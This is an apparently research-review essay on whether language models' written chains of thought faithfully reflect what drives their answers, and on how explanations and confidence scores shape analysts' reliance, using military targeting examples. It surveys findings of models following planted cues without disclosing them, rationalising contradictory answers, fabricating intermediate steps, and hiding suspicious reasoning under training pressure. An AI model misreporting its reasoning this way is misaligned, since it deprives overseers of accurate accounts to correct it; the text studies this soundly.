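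*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the stated steps rather than on something else, and the text should include every critical cause, though not every activation. Many researchers assume that chains of thought meet these conditions. A language model classified a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and by its classification 217 relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

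### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the reasoning text. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They cut off each chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer after the first sentence was the same as the answer after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences had made no difference.

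In another version, they put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the population that had at least four, which is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and then chose 4.67% from the options, so this answer did depend on the reasoning.

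The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns are averages over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text, so 0.44 means the answer changed roughly 44% of the time.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
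| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer it would have given without writing out its reasons. Reasoning mattered much more for algebra problems, which the model could rarely solve without it. A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did on seven of the eight question sets, probably because it could answer fewer questions without reasoning.

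Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model used its written reasoning in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model was not storing useful information in its choice of words. Both results are for a 2023 model and may not hold for later models with much more training in reasoning.

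If the answer stays the same in the cutting test, the model did not need the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be accurate. For example, a model could recognise a launch tube at once and then truthfully write that it saw one. A chain of thought can also affect the answer but leave out something else that affected it. To find such an omission, a tester needs to know in advance what else affected the answer.

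### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers supply a possible cause for a model's answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer more often than chance would explain, the cue influenced its answers. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

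Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this question in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice prompts with worked examples, rearranged so that the correct option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

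In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the hinted answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Longer reasoning had therefore not solved the problem of models leaving such hints out of their written reasons.

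Suppose a language model that can read images now chooses the label in the launcher entry, after writing a line of reasoning. In an invented test, a tester runs the satellite image through the model 20 times, and it answers "lorry" 18 times and "mobile launcher" twice. The tester then adds a line to the file, "Analyst's note: previously assessed as mobile launcher", and runs it another 20 times. The model now answers "mobile launcher" 16 times. In three of those 16 runs the reasoning mentions the note, and in the other 13 it cites only the long chassis and the tube.

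Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a measure that fits this case. They take the share of runs in which the model follows the cue without acknowledging it, and subtract the share in which it gives the same answer with no cue:

$$\Delta = \frac{13}{20} - \frac{2}{20} = 0.55.$$

Each of the 13 entries would look like careful image analysis. An investigator who read one after a mistaken strike would look for a fault in how the model interprets vehicles, even though the note caused the error. The 20 runs matter because the model sometimes answered "mobile launcher" without any note. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise argues that a single run of any faithfulness test cannot be definitive, because a model's output varies from run to run.

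### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue experiments do not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so any written account leaves things out. A chain of thought that cites the chassis and the tube may be true but incomplete.

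The study first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered general-knowledge and science questions that each came with one of three cues: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, an answer hidden in the file's formatting, or black squares that marked an option. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the cue.

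Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. So the reasoning often affected the answer, even though it did not mention the cue. The two findings are compatible if the cue changes the reasoning and the reasoning then changes the answer.

In the invented test, the note might lead the model to describe a drainpipe as a launch tube, and that description might then lead to the label. A tester could check this by removing the note but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote while the note was there. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Zaman and Srivastava also used. The indirect effect is

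$$P(\text{launcher} \mid \text{no note, reasoning written with note}) - P(\text{launcher} \mid \text{no note, reasoning written without note}).$$

If the model still answers "mobile launcher" in 12 of 20 runs with the borrowed reasoning, the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The note's total effect was 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so most of it passed through the written description. The sentence about the tube would then be a cause of the label, but an investigator would still not know why the model had described a drainpipe as a tube. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can carry part of a cue's influence in this way without mentioning the cue.

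Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the cue. For one model, when the cue was the professor's remark, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that the model left the cue out of a single answer because it lacked room. But a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of runs would get nearly the same figure, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. An audit log normally stores one run, so its reader would not see a mention that appeared only in the other 15. When the cue was the hidden answer or the black squares, extra samples made little difference.

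Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue doesn't prove the stated reasons are false. But omitting the decisive cause can do as much harm as inventing one, because either can lead an investigator to fix the wrong thing.

Some tests look at more than a single planted cue. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer with those the model mentions in its explanation. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations in three models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to related questions, and reports that they do. For instance, if a model says it labeled a vehicle "launcher" because of its tube, the observer would predict a different label for the same vehicle without the tube. Both results can be true, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and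 still omit a cause that matters in one case.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

Tests that use hidden answers and rearranged letters could be criticised as artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. They had removed pairs for which "no" could be correct both times, so a model that answered "no" to both questions contradicted itself.

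Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself when comparing the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. The same fact should have led it to answer "yes" when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation looks reasonable to a reader who sees only that one.

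Arcuschin and colleagues gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, running each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for models that reasoned at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

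These low rates are compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues that the same two models usually failed to mention a hint. Chen's percentages cover only cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, while Arcuschin's cover all pairs, including the great majority that gave the models no trouble. Arcuschin's figures suggest that such models seldom contradict themselves on simple comparisons, but they provide little evidence of how often the models disclose an outside influence.

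The cause of the contradictions is also less certain than with a planted cue. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning would accurately record what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could predict some of the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" from its activations before it began to reason, but they call their evidence preliminary. The method is still useful to a buyer because it requires neither the model's weights nor an answer key. An armed force could ask the model whether one convoy reached a bridge before another, then swap the two convoys and check whether the answers contradict each other.

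### How Claude added 36 and 59

To compare a model's written reasons with its computation, researchers have to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One group of activations produced a rough estimate of the sum, while another computed the last digit exactly. The model combined the two to get 95.

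When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the model had apparently used a different method. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to do sums separately, by whatever method worked.

Barez and colleagues treat this as an omission because Claude left out its shortcuts. That seems too mild, since Claude also described carrying a 1, which the researchers did not find. However, the researchers' method captures only part of the model's computation, so they could have missed some of the procedure.

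In the same study, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. It could not calculate the cosine, but the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. Claude's written account was faithful on an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64. Its activations included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, consistent with what it wrote.

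This kind of inspection is far too slow for routine use. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an intelligence file can contain thousands of words.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The strongest case for reading chains of thought concerns tasks that a model cannot do without them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if a cue is too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the work has to appear in the text, where a reader can find it.

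Dhoot and colleagues tested the idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have newer successors. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a block of metadata above the question. The complex cue gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the planted answer is C.

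All eleven models followed the simple cue more often than chance, often without acknowledging it. The measure $\Delta$ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. After subtracting chance, GPT-5.5 gave the planted wrong answer without attributing it to the cue on more than a third of the questions it was able to answer. With complex cues, $\Delta$ fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex cues, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

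The study does not establish whether models ignored the complex cues because they could not decode them or because they decoded them but were less inclined to use them. Either way, models rarely used these cues without acknowledging them. How often a model followed a cue did not predict how often it left the cue out of its written reasons. Gemini 3 Flash followed cues most often but was about average at disclosing them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and disclosed them the least.

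How hard a task is depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a model needed its chain of thought to decode a cue by subtracting its accuracy without reasoning from its accuracy with reasoning. For cues based on multiplying large numbers, the difference was between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could usually decode them without writing anything. A tester who shows that one model needs to write out its reasoning for a task cannot assume that its successor does.

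Models also tended to write out the calculation when they did not need to. The rate at which they followed a cue without acknowledging it was at most 0.30 for every model and type of complex cue. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that models may not keep writing out the calculation, because nothing forces them to.

The argument from difficulty gives little reason to trust the written reasons for the launcher entry, because a model can follow a simple cue, such as an analyst's note that names the label, without mentioning it. The chain of thought should be more informative when a model works out whether a convoy could have reached a crossing by dawn, given its speed, the route and two closed roads. If the model cannot do that calculation without writing it down, a reader can check the distances and times it used.

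### What training does to the reasons

Dhoot and colleagues also used 100 questions and the simple cue to follow one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check.

| After training on | Followed the cue | Did not acknowledge it, among those | Still named the metadata, among the unacknowledged |
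|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| Better and worse answers | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| Checked answers | 10% | 51% | 76% |

After the first stage, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it would give the planted answer anyway. After the second, it was more likely to write an argument that ended at the planted answer and present it as its own. The final stage made the model less likely to adopt the planted answer but did not significantly change how often it acknowledged the cue.

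The last column suggests that the middle column overstates how much was hidden. Another language model judged whether each text relied on the planted answer, and many of the texts that it judged did not rely on it still mentioned the metadata somewhere, so a careful human reader might have become suspicious.

Studies of other models point to a conflict between training for correct answers and training for faithful reasons. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, like those in the invented test. Rewarding them for correct answers often made their reasoning less faithful as training went on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can improve a model's results while its use of shortcuts remains under-reported. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning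 via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), when the researchers simply added the reward for faithfulness to the reward for correctness, the two seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its reasoning allowed a second model to predict its answers to altered questions. If the reasoning left out a note that had influenced the answer, the second model would wrongly predict the answer for the same file without the note, and the first model would get a lower reward. The training made reasoning more faithful about cues that push a model towards an answer, but not about cues that push it away from one. A model trained this way might therefore disclose the note "launcher" but not the note "this is not a launcher".

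Developers also have difficulty choosing what to reward. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of faithfulness when nobody knows the model's real reasoning, so every score is a proxy. A model's score can improve without its stated reasoning becoming more faithful. Dhoot and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can remove the suspicious text without stopping the behaviour.

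### Can a model report its own internal states?

Instead of reading the chain of thought, an investigator could ask the model directly whether the note influenced it. The answer would be useful only if the model has some access to its own computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for such access. The model's report must be accurate and must change if the internal state changes. The model also must not have inferred the state from its earlier output, as a person might infer from their typing errors that they are tired. A model that writes "I relied on the vehicle's shape" after every image could often be right, even though its report doesn't change with its internal state.

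Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models by activation steering, adding a direction for "all caps" to the model's activations and asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything it could have used to guess the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. The rest of what they wrote about the experience may have been invented.

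In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked the model about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he had also added the direction for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, the model answered that the word was intended. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which is evidence of real access to them. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter the activations can change the report.

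Later studies disagree about how far this ability extends. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it, so the text was the same with and without the injection. Under some prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the visible text fixed and found that altering the activations changed the model's reports.

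*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that a language model reported an injected "pain" state no more often than in matched control runs, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. After training, the same model could name the state without error, so the information had been available earlier but the model had not used it when asked.

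All these experiments involve strong, artificial changes to a model's activations. To report which of several documents decided a label, a model would have to detect a much subtler influence, and in Lindsey's tests Opus 4 and 4.1 failed to report even the injected concepts about four times in five. A model's denial that the analyst's note affected its answer is therefore weak evidence, and rerunning the file without the note is a much better test.

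### Tests on military and intelligence tasks

No planted-cue experiment on a military or intelligence task seems to be public. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, the nearest published work on military scenarios, Nias, Aryal and colleagues asked language models about naval situations, such as whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage or withdraw from an adversary's vessel. People then rated 240 answers on five-point scales. The answers averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility, but only 2.43 for how clearly they conveyed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters often disagreed, especially about the reasoning. The researchers did not change any inputs to see what determined an answer, so the ratings can't show whether the reasons the models gave were the ones that produced their answers.

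*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes a test closer to intelligence work, in which language models searched computer records for signs of a cyberattack and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For attacks that the models identified correctly, the explanations scored between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task, for how well they matched what the attackers had done. Such explanations would be useful to an analyst, but they could describe the attack accurately and still leave out what led to the verdict, such as a suspicious file name that the model had learned to associate with attacks.

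In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) write that an AI's explanation of a military plan "may bear little resemblance to the AI's actual computational path". Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at Army Cyber Command. They argue for this claim but don't test it. They propose that commanders rely less on explanations and more on agreement between several independently developed systems, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. This could catch errors peculiar to one model, but it would do little about the analyst's note, because every system that reads the file also reads the note. If they all follow it, a commander will see several systems agree on "mobile launcher", each with a sentence about the tube.

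## How do scores and explanations affect the people who read them?

An analyst who opens the launcher entry can judge from the screen only how plausible the explanation is, because the screen does not show the computation behind it. Suppose one classifier relies on the launch tube and another on the gravel, and a faulty attribution program highlights the tube for both. The map is right for the first classifier and wrong for the second, but even a skilled analyst cannot tell this from the screen, which looks the same in both cases.

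Careful readers can still catch some bad explanations, such as a sentence about a launch tube under a picture of an empty field. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared the plausibility and faithfulness of heat maps from image networks trained with guidance about which evidence to use. Some training methods made the maps more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently. Another made the networks rely more on the object and less on misleading shortcuts, but could make the maps less faithful. An analyst who knew that a classifier had stopped relying on gravel therefore could not assume that its heat maps were accurate.

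### Acceptance and error detection

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Psychologists often call over-reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. One form of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it performs well. A display that makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

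In an invented trial, analysts review 100 launcher labels, of which 80 are right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With explanations, the analysts accepted four more wrong labels, each of which could lead to an attack on a lorry. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised the analysts' accuracy from 76% to 80%, but accuracy rose only because most of the labels were right to begin with.

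Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general readiness to say yes. With $H$ for the share of right labels accepted and $F$ for the share of wrong labels accepted,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater readiness to accept. In the invented trial, $d'$ hardly changes (from 1.09 to 1.03), while $c$ falls from −0.29 to −0.77. The explanations made the analysts more agreeable without making them better at spotting errors.

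*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 AI models that judged whether answers were correct. Plausible explanations made the models reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, by 10.7 percentage points with a plain prompt. Text that had the form of an explanation but contained nothing specific about the question moved the models slightly towards rejection, so extra text alone did not make them more accepting. Explanations that did not match the question made all 14 models much more likely to reject the answer. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly responded to plausible explanations. People may react differently, but the result is directly relevant to any armed force that plans to have one language model check another's recommendations.

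### Soldiers and advice from machines

Governments have worried mainly about people relying too heavily on AI. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that urges states to train personnel against automation bias (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Experiments with military personnel have found less automation bias than this concern would suggest.

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who did the work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information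 came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

According to the abstract, adding explanations reduced this reluctance. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract calls the additions "explainable AI" features, a term that could cover anything from a heat map to a list of documents. A reader who commented on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) described them as three points of source data for each strike scenario. If that is right, the experiment tested whether officers respond to evidence about the target, not whether they respond to an account of the system's computation.

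Source data can be very useful to officers, who can weigh and perhaps check a phone intercept, a location or an informant's report. But the same three items could appear on the screen whether the system had relied on all of them, one of them or something else. The drop in reluctance therefore does not show whether officers can recognise a faithful explanation, or whether they were shown one.

The finding of no automation bias means only that officers did not favour the machine over human colleagues. They could still have approved too many strikes, whether the machine or a colleague recommended them. To measure over-reliance directly, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong.

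In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

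The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less often than the public did. On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, background in AI and performance during practice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance when there are two possible answers.

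Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, with "algorithm aversion" rates of 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures look misleading because they seem to include people who answered correctly at the start and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed. The cadets' rate is a share of 516 trials. If 236 cadets each saw five easier images, four-ninths of them with advice from an algorithm, there would be about 524 easier trials with algorithmic advice. The 516 therefore appear to be nearly all of those trials, including the ones in which the cadet had no reason to change an answer.

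A rough correction makes the cadets look better. About 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice, and cadets changed their answer in 29 of those. If their first answers were as accurate as their answers during practice, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times, so they accepted it in about half of those cases. Wrong advice would have contradicted them about 199 times, and they followed it in 20 cases, or 10%. The time limit probably lowered their initial accuracy, which would change these estimates somewhat. Even so, the cadets seem to have followed good advice far more readily than bad advice, probably because they could look at the aircraft again.

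The Australian Army funded a test with more realistic scenes. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed videos to 81 trainee officers, who used a mouse to control a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In some clips a stranger with a rifle threatened friendly troops, and in others the stranger carried only a phone or a camera. Some clips had labelled boxes like those of an image classifier, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

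Correct labels could have helped a lot in one set of clips. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees who saw the sharper footage made the right choice about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. A label that identified the camera could have prevented many of the mistaken shots. In the other set, trainees were right about 95% of the time in sharp footage, so labels could hardly have improved their decisions. With 81 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

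### Does a displayed score help?

Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after the favourable description and 4.6% after the cautious one. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate after either description (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated.

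The researchers chose the description and the correctness of the advice independently, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other one, and cadets who trusted it more gained nothing by doing so. Their greater trust would be sensible in the field if the adviser had been tested under similar conditions, but the experiment shows only that they believed the description. Nobody in the military experiments appears to have seen a numerical confidence score like the 0.91 in the launcher entry.

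In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from a system that was right 81% of the time. When the system's confidence score (its top probability) was below 90%, the clinicians trusted its suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. Scores of 90% or more did not significantly increase trust or agreement. The scores may not account for all of the difference, because the clinicians went through the stages of the experiment in a fixed order and the images with low scores may have been harder.

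Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led to over-reliance and made the clinicians less accurate, but the published numbers probably contain a mistake. They show that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for high scores, with a p-value of 0.020, and by 8.7 points for low scores, with a p-value of 0.675. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.) These figures imply standard errors of 0.6 and 21 points, which are too far apart to be likely in the same experiment. If the two p-values are swapped, the standard errors are nearly equal, at 3.6 and 3.7 points. In that case the clinicians did worse on images with low scores, and the results are not evidence that high scores caused over-reliance.

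Readers also have to understand what a displayed uncertainty means. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested software that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need. It drew a shaded band around each forecast, wider when the forecast was more uncertain. The 16 hospital staff were very good at finding the days that required action, with average F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 (F1 combines missed days and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, even though a button opened an explanation of the bands.

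The bands also lowered readers' confidence in their own decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be good when forecasts are uncertain, but these readers often misread the bands, so they may have become cautious about the wrong days.

In other experiments, information about a system's confidence helped people judge when to rely on it. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots followed a system blindly less often when they could see continually updated information about its confidence. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer screening in which people adjusted their reliance better when the system expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. The launcher screen could similarly show "right in 91 of 100 similar cases" instead of 0.91. That wording would also make it easier to ask the supplier which cases count as similar,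 and whether it tested the classifier only in a desert.

### Does an explanation help?

Written explanations can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied more on a language model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or not. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants were right only 17.2% of the time. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. An analyst who doesn't ask a follow-up question is unlikely to discover the note that led a model to its label. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies from 2026 in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even though its answers were wrong.

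The effect of an explanation depends heavily on what the reader already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants first rated how familiar they were with each problem. Those who knew how to solve it performed very well with just a summary of the model's reasoning, and rarely accepted a wrong answer. Those who were unsure were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short supporting explanation. They did better when the explanation gave the case for and against the answer. In the launcher example, a two-sided explanation might add that a drainpipe on a builder's lorry would look much the same from above.

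An expert on an adversary's vehicles may be able to reject a bad explanation quickly, but a commander who receives the same log entry after it has passed through three other people may have nothing to compare it with. A 2023 monograph from the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence officers, reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system's recommendations were more explainable. People who considered themselves experts still engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The result shows that advice can help people who are reluctant to take it, but it may not carry over to identifying targets, because the recommendations concerned the settings of a user interface.

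The nurse-scheduling study is unusual because its explanations were, by design, true accounts of the software's computation. The software searched for changes to the schedule that lowered a penalty score, and each explanation gave the part of the penalty that a change reduced most, such as overstaffing. Staff liked the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions without them, an average of 4.44 out of six compared with 4.50 with explanations.

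The explanations did change where people looked. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the average share of time spent looking at the schedule fell from 73% to 65%, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by hand. That could save time, but the schedule was also the independent evidence a planner could use to test the suggestions. Similarly, an analyst who spends longer reading the sentence about the tube may spend less time examining the satellite image.

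These experiments with people varied the adviser, the correctness of the advice, or the kind and amount of explanation. None varied only whether the explanation was faithful, so it is unknown how often a military reader would notice if someone replaced a faithful heat map with a merely plausible one.

### Why people rely too much or too little

The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for people who could not easily check the answer than for people who could. The Australian trainees could check because they watched the stranger themselves, and the cadets could because they had a guide to the shapes of wings and tails. People who ask a language model a difficult question often have only its answer and explanation. A commander with a blurred image, or a rating based on thousands of messages, is closer to their position than to the trainees'.

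Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and think this may partly explain why the labels had no effect. In the field, people may come to trust a system because it has been right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A long run of good results could leave analysts least prepared for the first image from a new region, where the classifier is most likely to fail.

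The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. This may have protected them, since they had already studied the aircraft and had a judgement of their own to defend. Most targeting software presumably shows the machine's label as soon as the analyst looks at the screen. None of the military experiments compared the two sequences.

High stakes may make people less willing to agree with a system. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* were most reluctant when the collateral damage would be greatest, but they knew that researchers were watching, and real operators may face more pressure to agree. Shereshevsky gives the example of a system that generates fifty targets a day where people would find a hundred in a year. An officer with fifty files to review may not read the last as carefully as the first. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that Israeli operators approved some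 of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security. Relying on later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of such hasty decisions were probably wrong.

Distrusting a system's output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training analysts simply to be sceptical might lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones.

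The military experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not point it out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study excluded these errors because participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice. An analyst who has learned to rely on the labels may not look for a civilian bus that went unlabeled because it scored just below the threshold.

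### What an acceptance rate can reveal

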